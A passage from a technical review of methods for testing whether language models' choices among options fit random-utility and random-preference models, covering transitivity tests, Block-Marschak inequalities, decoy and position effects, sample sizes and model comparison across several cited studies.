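If a mixture caused strong transitivity to fail, we would expect the models with the largest failures to need the most components. The published figures don't show this pattern.

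| Model and item set | Typical shortfall from strong transitivity, beyond sampling error | Effective number of components |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 points | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 4.1 points | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Moral Machine | 3.3 points | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, half-lives | 2.1 points | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, half-lives | 1.9 points | 1.99 |
| Gemma 4 31B, jokes | 1.1 points | 3.12 |

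OLMo 3 7B violates strong transitivity badly on half-lives, but the fitted mixture has only one component. Eight of the 28 combinations of model and item set had an effective number of components of 1.00. Something other than a mixture must be causing the violations in those cases, and unequal variances are an obvious candidate. The fairest alternative to compare with the mixture would be a model with one score and one variance per item, but nobody has reported how well it predicts the same hidden pairs.

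The jokes show the opposite problem, which is that the fitting procedure can find several components where they do little to improve predictions. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small predictive gains on the jokes to fits close to a single component, but their table gives between 1.6 and 3.5 components for five of the seven models. The procedure also tends to be less reliable near its limit. In tests on simulated data, recovery got worse with five true components, and DeepSeek-R1 14B's figure of 4.89 on the Moral Machine is close to that.

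### Position and label effects that look like intransitivity

Fixing the wording and the order, as Chawla and colleagues did in their controls, rules out one artefact but leaves another, caused by position bias. Suppose a model has fixed scores of 1.4 for a, 1.2 for b and 0 for c, with logistic noise, and adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The experimenter always lists c before a and a before b.

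| Pair | Listing c, a, b | Average of both listings |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 77% | 54% |
| b over c | 55% | 73% |
| a over c | 60% | 76% |

In the fixed listing, strong transitivity requires the model to choose a over c at least 77% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time, even though its valuation is fixed and its noise identical. Averaging the two listing orders removes the violation, because the averaged probability again depends only on the score gap and rises with it. A failure of strong transitivity is therefore more convincing if it appears in each order and in the average of the two, under one wording. Chawla and colleagues describe such an average, but their table of controls covers only the fixed orders.

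Labels may be a more serious problem. Each item in their prompts had a random letter as its label, which should prevent a model's bias towards the letter A from favouring particular items. But the published algorithm draws two letters once for each pair and uses them in all of that pair's questions. If a model is biased towards some letters, each pair therefore gets its own constant bias, which repeating the questions does not remove.

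Suppose the model finds three jokes equally funny, and the letters labelling the options shift the log-odds by 0.4 on each pair, which moves a choice probability from 50% to 60%. If the favoured letter falls on x against y, on y against z, and on z against x, the model picks x over y 60% of the time, y over z 60% of the time, and x over z 40% of the time. This is the pattern that identifies a mixture. Drawing new letters on every call would avoid the problem. Chawla and colleagues note that one could repeat the analysis with fixed labels, but they report only the controls for wording and order.

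### Five models and seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested a fixed ordering and a mixture directly, and they kept every condition separate. They read first-token probabilities from five models for 21 pairs of moral violations in each of six blocks, which differed in severity, and they presented each pair in both orders. This gave 60 choice sets of 21 probabilities each. The violations in the most severe block include a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats, which breaks a principle of physical care, and an ambassador who jokes abroad about the stupidity of his own country's people, which breaks a principle of loyalty.

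Three tests were applied to each set. The first, weak transitivity, checks whether some ordering of the seven principles agrees with at least half the choices on every pair. The second raises that threshold to 90%. The third checks whether any mixture of orderings could produce the choice probabilities. This requires more than the triangle condition, which is not sufficient for six or more options.

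1. List all 5,040 possible orderings of seven principles.
2. Turn each ordering into 21 zeros and ones, one for each pair, with a one where the ordering ranks the first-named principle higher.
3. Search for weights on the 5,040 orderings that are never negative, add up to 1, and reproduce all 21 probabilities.

A standard technique called linear programming can carry out the search, and it also shows when no such weights exist.

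| Model | Sets that fit one ordering | Sets that fit one ordering at 90% | Sets that fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| *Total* | *36 of 60 (60%)* | *8 (13%)* | *13 (22%)* |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices have only partial and unstable structure. But the choices contained no cycle in 36 of 60 sets (60%), far more than we would expect from a model with no ordering at all. If a coin toss decided which principle won each pair, there would be 2²¹ (2,097,152) equally likely patterns, and only 5,040 of them contain no cycle. The chance of passing would then be 0.24%, or about one set in 400.

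The sets that failed also have far fewer cycles than coin tosses would produce, and most are close to an ordering. Seven principles form 35 triples, and coin tosses would make a quarter of them cyclic on average, or nearly nine. In the appendix, 15 of the 24 failing sets contain one cyclic triple, and none contains more than five.

Choosing more transitively than a coin toss doesn't show that a model ranks moral principles, however. A model that always picked the longer sentence would also have a perfect ordering. The coin-toss baseline also varies between studies, because it depends on the number of options. Coin tosses produce an ordering 75% of the time with three options and 12% with five, so an ordering of three options is very weak evidence that a model isn't choosing at random.

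A model that always picked the first-listed scene could pass a transitivity test without regard to content. If the experimenter lists the seven scenes in the same sequence for every pair, this model's choices follow that sequence, and reversing the list reverses its ranking. Some of the models' rankings came close to reversing. In the fourth block, Gemini ranked physical care first and loyalty last under one order, but under the other it ranked authority and loyalty at the top and physical care at the bottom. An experimenter can guard against this by listing each scene first in three of its six pairs, in a rotating pattern. A model that always picks the first scene then produces 14 cycles, the most that seven options allow.

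Wasson and colleagues found that in 8 of 30 cases, switching the order changed whether a set fitted one ordering. In 5 of 30, it changed whether the set fitted a mixture.

The appendix also shows that 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture, and all 13 fitted a single fixed ordering as well. For these moral choices, at least, a fixed ordering with uneven errors explains everything that random preference explains.

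### How an exact test punishes decisive models

The gap between 60% and 22% is partly an effect of how the tests treat very small numbers. For three options that a model ranks x, y, z, we can rewrite the triangle condition in terms of the minority choices:

P(z over x) ≤ P(y over x) + P(z over y).

Suppose a model picks x over y 99.9% of the time, y over z 99.8% of the time, and x over z 99.5% of the time. The minority shares are 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%. The third is larger than the sum of the first two, so no mixture of orderings fits, and the whole set of 21 pairs fails even though the model almost always follows one ordering.

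This happened in the real data, where at least three of the eight sets that passed the 90% test failed the mixture test. In a set that passes the 90% test, the minority share on any pair is at most 10%, so no triangle inequality can fail by more than 10 points, and the actual failures may be far smaller. Their size matters, but Wasson and colleagues report only whether each set passed. They allowed for rounding error, but the paper has an unfilled placeholder where the size of the allowance should be.

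The test of a single ordering has the same weakness near 50%. If a model chooses A over B 51% of the time, B over C 51% of the time, and A over C 49% of the time, its choices form a cycle and fail the test, though it is almost indifferent among the three options. Regenwetter and colleagues warn about this in forced-choice experiments, since people who don't care which option they get will often produce cycles by accident.

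Sampling error makes small violations hard to detect in people. If a person's true shares were 99%, 98% and 95%, the triangle condition would fail by 2 points. But over 20 repeats we would expect about one stray choice on the last pair and probably none on the others, which is far from statistically significant. The students in the 2011 experiment could have violated the condition this slightly and still passed, so pass rates of 22% for language models and almost 100% for people don't show that people are more orderly.

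A better report would give the distance to the nearest mixture. The same linear program can find the weights that minimize the largest error on any pair. In the example with 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.5%, moving each probability by 0.07 percentage points is enough to reach a mixture. Wasson and colleagues have published all 60 sets of probabilities, so anyone could calculate these distances.

### What pooling does to the result

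Researchers often average a model's answers over wordings, orders and topics before they look for a ranking. Wasson and colleagues checked the effect of this by averaging each model's 12 probabilities for each pair of principles and running the same tests on the averages.

After averaging, four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture, including Gemini, which had not fitted a mixture in any of its 12 separate sets. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. Wasson and colleagues call this ranking an artefact and say that it matches none of the separate sets. That is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but the paper's appendix lists the same ranking for GPT-5.2's fourth block in both orders. Severity may also have contributed to the ranking, since human raters judged the physical-care scene worse than the loyalty scene in every block.

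Averaging choice probabilities makes it easier for a mixture of orderings to fit them. If two sets of probabilities each come from such a mixture, their average comes from the two mixtures combined, so it must fit too. But averaging sets that do not fit can easily produce one that does.

| Condition | x over y | y over z | x over z | Fits a mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 100% | 100% | 50% | no |
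| Second wording | 0% | 0% | 50% | no |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | yes |

Averaging over conditions that disagree also tends to pull probabilities towards one half, where the triangle condition is easier to satisfy. Any three probabilities between one third and two thirds satisfy it.

However, averaging conditions that each follow a single ordering can produce a cycle. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 90%, 60% and 90% in one condition and 20%, 90% and 0% in another. Each condition follows an ordering, but the averages of 55%, 75% and 45% form a cycle. This may have happened with Llama 4. Its choices fitted a single ordering in four of its 12 sets, and no set had more than five cycles, but the average across sets had 11 cycles.

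### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chawla and colleagues conclude that several orderings describe language models better than one. Wasson and colleagues find little evidence of several orderings and conclude that, where there is structure, one ordering usually explains it. The two papers use the name "random utility" for different models. The "general random utility model" that most of Wasson and colleagues' sets fail is a mixture of orderings, whereas the model that Chawla and colleagues reject has identical noise around fixed scores.

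The two studies' findings are compatible, because a model with one ordering and uneven errors would produce the main result of each. Such a model fails strong transitivity, passes weak transitivity, and often fails the mixture test. Chawla and colleagues did not test whether a mixture could reproduce their probabilities exactly, and Wasson and colleagues did not test strong transitivity.

Pooling probably explains some of the remaining difference. Chawla and colleagues fixed the wording and order when they checked strong transitivity, but they fitted the components to data pooled over all eight conditions. Some of their prompts cast the model as a professional comedian. If the comedian has different taste in jokes, the pooled data contain two orderings because of the difference in prompts. Gemma 4 31B on jokes fits this reading, since it had 3.1 components in the pooled data and one of the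 smallest shortfalls within fixed conditions. Fitting the components separately in each condition would test this. If the same components appeared with the same weights in every condition, they would come from the model rather than the prompts.

The studies also differed in their models, their questions and how they read choices. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off, while several of Chawla and colleagues' models reasoned before answering. The mixture account might do better with reasoning, because a sampled chain of reasoning is one of the few places where a model could literally draw an ordering. Neither study compared the same model with and without reasoning.

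### Running the test on new options

Five options are a good number to start with. Checking the 20 triangle inequalities is then enough to determine whether a mixture of orderings fits, and a model that chose at random in each pair would be consistent with a single ordering only 12% of the time. The experimenter should write one prompt, draw new labels on every call, list each option first in two of its four pairs, and then repeat the test with each pair reversed. The table of patterns above can be used to classify each set of three options, separately for each order and for the average of the two.

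The best evidence for a mixture that pairs can provide is a cycle in the majority choices that appears in both orders, with shares well away from 50%. A clear failure of the triangle condition is evidence against a mixture. Before accepting that evidence, the experimenter should read the model's answers on the pair with the unexpectedly even split, since a refusal to decide would explain the failure.

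If only strong transitivity fails, the similarity of the options won't show whether the cause is a mixture of orderings or noise that depends on how hard two options are to compare. Both make choices between similar options more consistent, the mixture because similar options tend to rise and fall together from one ordering to the next.

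## Testing with menus of three or more options

A choice between two options shows only which one a model ranks higher. A choice among three shows which one it ranks first, so larger menus can test both accounts in a way that pairs can't. If a model picks B over A 30% of the time, both accounts imply that it will pick B no more than 30% of the time when a third option is added.

### Regularity

Regularity is the rule that adding an option can't raise another option's share. For example, adding T, a 45% chance of $90, to a menu of A (the certain $40) and B (the even chance of $100) can't raise the share of A or B. B dominates T because it offers a better chance of a bigger prize. A doesn't dominate T, because T can pay more than $40.

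Three orderings put B above A: B, A, T; B, T, A; and T, B, A. A model that draws any of them picks B from the pair. From the menu of three, it picks B only if it drew one of the first two, since the last one puts T on top. Therefore

P(B from A, B and T) = P(B over A) − weight of the ordering T, B, A.

An ordering's weight can't be negative, so adding an option to the menu can't raise B's share. The same reasoning covers any menu, because an option ranked first in a large menu is also ranked first in every smaller menu that contains it. It also covers fixed valuations with noise on the options, since each set of noise draws produces an ordering.

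The accounts differ on how far the shares of A and B should fall. A random-preference model whose orderings respect dominance never ranks T above B, so it never picks T, and A and B keep their shares of 70% and 30%. Gumbel noise around the square-root utilities gives T 16%, A 59% and B 25%. A share of 30% for B therefore favours the random-preference model, a share of 25% favours the Gumbel model, and a share clearly above 30% counts against both.

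### The Block-Marschak inequalities

With three options, the subtraction in the formula above recovers the weight of every ordering. The table gives these weights for two imaginary models that both pick A over B 70% of the time. The first is the Gumbel-noise model, which also picks A over T 79% of the time and B over T 61%. The second picks A over T 78% of the time and B over T 98%. When offered all three options, the second model picks A 58% of the time, B 40% and T 2%.

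| Ordering, best first | How to find its weight | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, T | P(B over T) − share of B in the three | 61 − 25 = 36% | 98 − 40 = 58% |
| A, T, B | P(T over B) − share of T in the three | 39 − 16 = 23% | 2 − 2 = 0% |
| B, A, T | P(A over T) − share of A in the three | 79 − 59 = 20% | 78 − 58 = 20% |
| B, T, A | P(T over A) − share of T in the three | 21 − 16 = 5% | 22 − 2 = 20% |
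| T, A, B | P(A over B) − share of A in the three | 70 − 59 = 11% | 70 − 58 = 12% |
| T, B, A | P(B over A) − share of B in the three | 30 − 25 = 5% | 30 − 40 = **−10%** |

The weights add up to 100% in both columns, but the second model would need an ordering with a weight of −10%. Weights can't be negative, so no mixture of orderings can produce its choices, and neither can any fixed valuation with noise on the options. Testing only pairs would miss this, because the model's pairwise choices satisfy the triangle condition and some mixture of orderings would fit them.

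The requirement that all such weights be zero or more is the set of Block-Marschak inequalities. For an option x and a menu D that contains it, the general form is

Σ (−1)^(number of options in E but not in D) × P(x from E) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every menu E that includes all of D. The left side is the total weight of the orderings that rank every option outside D above x, and x above everything else in D.

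Regularity implies all of these inequalities when there are three options, but not when there are four. Suppose x is chosen over y 60% of the time, and its share falls to 40% when z is added, to 40% when w is added instead, and to 10% when both are added. No share rises when options are added, so regularity holds. But adding z alone lowers x's share by 20 points, as does adding w alone, so under random utility adding both can lower it by at most 40 points. Here it falls by 50. The inequality requires 60 − 40 − 40 + 10 to be at least 0, but it equals −10.

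Block and Marschak showed that every mixture of orderings satisfies these inequalities. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if the experimenter observes every menu and all the inequalities hold, some mixture of orderings reproduces the data exactly. Five options form ten pairs and 16 larger menus, and an experimenter can run the linear program described earlier over the 120 possible orderings.

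A failure of regularity rules out both random preference and option noise, as long as the valuations, noise and weights stay the same from menu to menu. This holds even if the model lapses at a constant rate, but not if it lapses more often on larger menus. If a model picks at random 4% of the time from pairs and 15% of the time from menus of three, the share of an option it would otherwise never choose rises from 2% to 5%, which breaks regularity. The test doesn't apply to comparison noise, which is defined only for pairs.

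### Luce's condition is much stronger

Luce's rule requires the odds between two options to be the same on every menu. If A beats B by 7 to 3 in a pair, the ratio must stay 7 to 3 no matter how many options are added. Among independent-noise models, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. Normal noise comes close, since adding a third option exactly as good as B raises the odds of A against B only from 2.33 to about 2.51.

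A mixture of orderings can violate constant odds. Suppose the third option is a reworded copy of B, and every ordering ranks the two versions of B next to each other. A keeps its 70% from the two-option menu and the two versions share the other 30%. If they split it evenly, the odds of A against B double to 4.67. Luce's rule would instead cut A's share to 7/13, or 54%. A failure of constant odds is therefore evidence against fixed scores with Gumbel noise, but not against random preference.

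Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran this test on jev-1.13.0, a commercial service that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They reported the results in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a preprint from the company AltSlate Labs. The tasks were classification problems with right answers, such as deciding what a bank customer is asking for, so the results concern confidence more than preference. Every kind of added option changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival. Even an irrelevant news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, about 1.2 to 1.4 times the variation between identical calls.

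They also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The right answer's average share was 65.6% before and 64.0% after, where Luce's rule predicts about 49%. The paraphrase received 12.4% and the original wording 23.6%. Rajput and colleagues place this between Luce's rule and a rival model in which the two wordings split their share equally. A mixture of orderings has no need of an equal split, though, and these averages fit one easily. (Averages over hundreds of items could still hide violations in some of them.)

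The effect of adding an option depends heavily on how a system scores its options. Kev-4B, which scores each option on its own and then normalizes the scores, kept the odds between existing options nearly constant. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model that had all the options in its prompt, was far less stable, and one added option shifted its log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1. A shift of 0.7 moves a 70% share to 82% or 54%, depending on its direction.

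### Eighteen watches

Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, applied the full set of inequalities to two low-cost language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The prompt told the model that it was buying one Apple Watch for itself and had to reply with the number of its choice. The 18 watches differed in features such as size, colour and price. The experiment used every pair, every set of three and 3% of the menus of each larger size, 8,807 menus in all. Each model received each menu 2,000 times, in a new random order each time.

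Eighteen options have 262,125 menus of two or more, so most were missing, and Falmagne's result doesn't apply directly. Chang and colleagues instead check whether any choice shares on the missing menus would satisfy all the inequalities. If none would, no mixture of orderings fits. Their method took about two minutes, while older methods had not finished the same calculation after 24 hours. They have released the software.

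The test rejected both models, with p-values of 0.000. The distance from the nearest mixture was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. To compute this distance:

1. List the model's choice share for every option on every menu it saw.
2. Find the mixture of orderings whose predicted shares are closest to that list.
3. Square each difference, add the squares, and take the square root.

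The total grows with the number of menus, so we divide it by the square root of 8,807 to get a typical distance per menu. GPT-6 Luna's total of 13.4 becomes 0.14, and the figure for DeepSeek V4 Flash is 0.08. A distance of 0.14 corresponds to moving 10 percentage points from one option to another on a menu, and 0.08 to moving about 5 points. A few menus with much larger errors could also produce these figures.

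The p-values alone are almost no help in judging the size of the departures. Each model answered about 17.6 million queries, and with 2,000 answers the standard error of a 50% share is only 1.1 points. Pooled over thousands of menus, departures of a point or so could produce a decisive rejection. Judging by the distances, the departures are larger than that. Sampling error explains little of them, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 11.9 to 14.8 for GPT-6 Luna and from 5.5 to 9.0 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

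In a pilot study of choice overload in the same paper, with 25 options and 301 menus, the distance from a mixture was 2.3, or 0.13 per menu. That is nearly as large as GPT-6 Luna's distance, but the p-value was 0.139. The pilot had fewer answers, so sampling error alone could produce a distance that large.

The best human comparison comes from McCausland and colleagues, who had 141 people choose six times from each of the 26 menus of two or more options that can be made from five lotteries. They found strong evidence against a mixture of orderings for only four people, and for most of the others the evidence in favour was moderate at best. Six answers per menu can reveal only large violations, so we can't conclude that people come closer to fitting a mixture than language models do.

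Chang and colleagues use the distance to measure departure from "stochastic rationality", and DeepSeek V4 Flash does better on this measure. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, object to this use. They describe a politician who tosses a coin before giving each opinion to decide whether to speak as a staunch republican or a socialist. This politician fits a mixture of two orderings perfectly and so has a distance of zero, but few people would call the behaviour rational. The objection doesn't affect whether random preference fits, because the politician is the kind of chooser that account describes.

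Neither distance identifies the cause of the failure. Of the 8,807 menus, 7,838 had four or more watches, so the models' choices could have fit a mixture on small menus but not on large ones. Recomputing the distance for menus of two, and then for menus of two and three together, would show the menu size at which the failure begins.

### Decoys

The second model in the table of orderings shows a *decoy effect*, also called the attraction or asymmetric dominance effect. T is worse than B in every way but not worse than A in every way, and adding T makes B more popular. Joel Huber and colleagues introduced the effect in 1982. McCausland and colleagues cite a 2006 survey that calls it "highly robust" in people and documented no other evidence against regularity. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) puts the shift in human choices at 20% to 30%.

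The evidence for language models is much thinner, and I would not estimate a rate from it. The same 2026 paper credits Itzhak and colleagues with finding the effect in models trained to follow instructions, but the 20% to 30% figure is for people. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) uses a suitable design, comparing how often a model picks option A from two options with how often it picks A when a decoy is present.

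Two of the studies already described come close to testing for a decoy effect. Buchanan and Foster's added portfolio was worse than both of the others, so it favoured neither. Rajput and colleagues added options similar to the wrong answer, which should have helped that answer if there were a general attraction effect. Instead, the log-odds moved 0.10 towards the right answer, because the added options took probability from the answer they resembled. But no option in a classification task dominates another, so the decoy effect could still appear with lotteries or products.

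An experimenter can easily run the proper test, which offers A and B alone, then with T, and then, in place of T, with a decoy for A, such as a certain $35. If T raises B's share and the certain $35 raises A's, the decoys caused the shifts. Both three-option menus can use the same layout, so a general effect of longer lists would not produce opposite shifts.

### When neither account fits

Experimenters should first check for position effects. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) includes a small experiment in which models chose among three products. Listing a product first lowered its chance of selection by an estimated 37.4 points for DeepSeek R1 and 16.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4, although the second figure was not statistically significant. Suppose a model that avoids the first position sees a pair in the order B, A and then a menu of three in the order T, B, A. Adding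 T moves B out of the first position, so B's share may rise even if T has no effect on how the model values B. Placing the new option last avoids this problem, and the experimenter should then repeat the test in all six orders.

Randomizing the order isn't always enough, because a model may not consider every option. Suppose a model always ranks x above y above z, with no noise, but reads only the first two entries of any list. It never picks y from the pair x and y, but from a randomly ordered menu of all three it picks y whenever x comes last, a third of the time. Regularity then fails by 33 percentage points despite the fixed ranking and random order. Chang and colleagues used menus of up to 18 watches, so something like this could have contributed to their rejections, though nobody has checked.

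In economics, *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) considers a chooser who first narrows the menu and then applies Luce's rule to what remains. Regularity holds for every possible set of utilities only if the narrowing is consistent, as it would be if the chooser kept the best options under a fixed valuation. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) explains the decoy effect through attention. Noticing either the decoy or the option that dominates it brings both to mind, so adding the decoy gives the dominating option a second chance of being considered.

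The remaining possibility is that an option's value itself depends on what else is on the menu. *DeepHalo* (2026), a neural network model of choice, represents an option's utility as a basic value plus adjustments for the other options present. A decoy raises the utility of the option that dominates it, and a similar rival lowers the utility of the option it resembles. For the second model in the table, adding T cuts the log-odds of A over B from 0.85 to 0.37, so B's adjustment would be 0.48 if A's were zero.

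*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows how such an adjustment could arise if a chooser ranks the options by prize and by chance of winning, then adds up the ranks. In the pair, B is first on prize and second on chance, and A is the reverse, so the chooser is indifferent. Adding T moves A to third on prize and leaves the other ranks of A and B unchanged, so the chooser now prefers B.

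The experimenter can separate the last two explanations by having the model restate every option before it chooses. If the violation disappears, the model was probably overlooking options. If the violation persists even with restatement and in every ordering of the list, a menu-dependent valuation becomes the better explanation.

In either case, utilities or ordering weights fitted to pairs shouldn't be used to predict choices from longer lists. Asking about the options separately avoids dependence on the menu but changes the task. When Rajput and colleagues replaced the list with one yes/no question per option, adding options no longer changed the relative scores, but the highest-scoring option was the right answer 8.7 points less often.

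## Sample sizes, model fitting and comparison

The worked examples so far have treated choice probabilities as known. If an experimenter samples answers instead of reading token probabilities, the number of calls needed depends on how far apart the accounts' predictions are.

In the common ratio test with r at a quarter, for example, a share of 88% stays at 88% under random expected utility and falls to 62% under independent noise. The standard formula for the number of calls per pair is

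n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 88% and 62%, the formula gives 40 calls per pair. Raising the chance of detection to 90%, by using 1.28 instead of 0.84, requires about 54 calls per pair.

The table applies the same standard to the other tests. The figures in the first two rows, where one share is close to zero, come from exact counts. For example, if the experimenter makes 20 calls with the menu of three and takes two or more choices of M as evidence of noise, lapses alone would produce that result about 3% of the time, and the experimenter would miss real noise less than 1% of the time.

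| Test | Shares to tell apart | Calls per menu |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance, $98 lottery against $100 lottery | 2% (lapses) and 45% (noise) | 10 |
| Betweenness, menu of three | M at 1.3% (lapses) and 31% (noise) | 20 |
| Common ratio, r = 1/4, starting at 88% | 88% and 62% | 40 |
| Betweenness, pairs, equal mixture | 88% and 73% | 110 |
| Common ratio, r = 1/4, starting at 70% | 70% and 55% | 170 |
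| Strong transitivity | 80% (required) and 70% | 290 |
| Majority cycle at 60%, 60%, 40% | each share and 50% | 290 |
| Regularity, B's share with a decoy | 30% and 40% | 350 |
| Triangle condition at 99%, 98%, 95% | a 2-point violation and none | 1,500 |

A common ratio study with 12 starting pairs, three values of r, both orders and 40 calls each requires 2,880 calls. The formula assumes that every call has the same probability. If a provider's system returned 60% for one batch of calls and 90% for the next, a large sample from a single batch would give a precise but wrong estimate. Spreading the calls over several days and comparing the batches guards against this.

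Dominance tests often find no violations, but the true rate may be small rather than zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of no violations in 300 answers would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so 300 answers without a violation put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate. This bound applies to the average over the pairs tested. If the 300 answers cover 30 pairs with 10 calls each, the rate on any one pair could be as high as 26% by the same 5% criterion.

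### Predictions on a boundary

Random preference predicts a violation rate of zero for dominance pairs, which is the lowest possible rate. Regularity has a similar limit. A model reaches it if no ordering puts the new option first, because B's share then stays the same.

Ordinary tests are unreliable at such edges. The textbook standard error for 0 violations in 300 answers is √(0 × 1/300), or zero, which would imply with certainty that violations never happen. If B's true share is the same on both menus, its observed share will still be higher on the larger menu about half the time because of sampling error, so an apparent violation of regularity is weak evidence by itself.

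A bootstrap handles this by simulating data from the account being tested. Suppose the model picks B in 30 of 100 calls when offered the pair and in 38 of 100 when offered the menu of three.

1. Find the shares closest to the data that regularity allows. Here they are 34% on both menus.
2. Simulate many data sets of the same size from those shares.
3. Count how many show a rise in B's share of 8 points or more.

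About 13% of the simulated data sets show a rise at least as large as the observed one, so the rise is weak evidence against regularity. The simulation has to start from the choice shares fitted under the regularity constraint. The more familiar bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, fails at a boundary, because 300 answers with no violations yield no violations however often one resamples them.

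A *Bayes factor* compares how probable the data are under two accounts, averaging over the values that each account allows. If one account fixes the violation rate at zero, 300 answers without a violation have a probability of 1. If the other gives equal weight to every rate from 0 to 50%, their average probability is 0.66%, so the Bayes factor is about 150 in favour of zero. But if the other account allows only rates from 0 to 2%, the factor drops to 6. The experimenter should therefore choose the range before seeing the data, ideally from the noise measured on pairs without dominance.

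Bayes factors can also provide evidence that two shares are equal, whereas a significance test can only fail to find a difference. Suppose the model picks the safer lottery in 88 of 100 calls both before and after scaling. Compared with an alternative in which the two shares are unrelated and each could be anything from 0 to 100%, the data favour equality by nearly 9 to 1. If the model instead picks it in 88 calls before scaling and 62 after, the data favour the alternative by about 1,500 to 1.

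### The likelihood of each account

Fitting a model means finding the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. If the model chose the safer lottery k times out of n on a pair, and an account predicts that choice with probability P, the logarithm of the likelihood is, up to a constant,

ln L = Σ [k ln P + (n − k) ln(1 − P)],

where the sum runs over all pairs. The accounts differ only in how they calculate P.

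Let the utility of x dollars be x^(1 − ρ), where ρ measures risk aversion. It is 0 for the dollar-counting chooser and 0.5 for the square-root chooser. Under independent noise, ρ is fixed and the noise has a scale s:

P = F((v(safer) − v(riskier)) / s).

Under random preference, the chooser draws a new ρ for each answer. Each pair has a switching value ρ*, and every draw above it favours the safer lottery. If H(t) is the probability of drawing a ρ below t, then

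P = 1 − H(ρ*).

For the choice between a certain $40 and an even chance of $100, ρ* solves 40^(1 − ρ) = ½ × 100^(1 − ρ), which gives ρ* ≈ 0.24. The scaled-down pair has the same ρ*.

As before, lapses change P to α/2 + (1 − α)P in either account. Random preference needs them because without them a single choice of a dominated lottery makes the likelihood of the entire data set zero. The usual test of whether α is needed compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with 3.84. But when there are no lapses, α is zero, the lowest value it can take, so the right cut-off in large samples is usually 2.71.

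The shape assumed for H can decide the comparison even when the data can't distinguish the two accounts. The square-root chooser with logistic noise takes certain payments of $10, $25, $40, $55 and $70 over the gamble 24%, 50%, 70%, 82% and 90% of the time. The switching values of ρ for those pairs are 0.70, 0.50, 0.24, −0.16 and −0.94. A random-preference model with 76%, 50%, 30%, 18% and 10% of its draws below those values reproduces all five shares exactly. If the experimenter instead assumes that ρ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5, scaled to give 70% at $40, the model predicts 34% at $10 and almost 100% at $70. It would then fit worse than the noise model only because of the assumed shape. The experimenter should include scaled-down pairs in the data and try more than one shape for H.

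### Held-out pairs and simulated data

A more flexible model nearly always fits the data used to fit it better, so the comparison should use pairs left out of the fitting. Holding out some of the calls for each pair isn't enough, because the remaining calls already show how often the language model chooses each option. The most informative split is to fit each account to the original pairs and predict choices on the scaled-down ones.

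The choice of score also matters, because log-likelihood can distinguish models that are equally accurate. If the true share for C over D is 62%, and random expected utility predicts 88% while the noise model predicts 62%, both models get the majority choice right and are 100% accurate. But over 40 answers, the likelihood of the data would typically be about 6,000 times higher under the noise model.

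To test the whole procedure, the experimenter then simulates a few hundred data sets from the fitted version of each account, using the planned menus and number of calls, fits both accounts to each data set and counts how often the account that generated the data wins. If random preference wins on 40% of the data sets generated from noise, its win on the real data is weak evidence for it. Chawla and colleagues ran a similar check on their mixture model, but they tested whether the fit recovered the right components, not whether it could recognize data from a different model.

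### The comparison on human choices

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, fitted the competing models to data from two samples of 46 people, who made 90 choices each. The model that fit best combined random preference and lapses with rank-dependent utility, the valuation from the betweenness tests that distorts probabilities.

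A common form of the distortion, proposed by the psychologist Drazen Prelec, is

w(q) = exp(−(−ln q)^γ).

When γ is 1, w(q) equals q and the chooser maximizes expected utility. When γ is 0.5, the chooser overweights small chances, treating a 50% chance as 43%, a 25% chance as 31% and a 12.5% chance as 24%.

With only three payoffs, we can set the utility of the lowest at 0, the middle at 1 and the highest at 1 + v. A small v means that the top payoff adds little, which makes the chooser cautious. A lottery's value is then

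w(chance of at least the middle payoff) + v × w(chance of the highest payoff).

Loomes and co-authors let v vary from choice to choice and kept γ fixed. Suppose v has a median of 0.6 and ln v is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If γ is 1, the chooser takes A over B when v is below 1, which happens 70% of the time, and takes C over D equally often. If γ is 0.5, the chooser takes A when v is below 1.30 (78% of the time) and C when v is below 0.30 (25% of the time). Random preference over rank-dependent orderings can therefore produce the crossing that random expected utility rules out.

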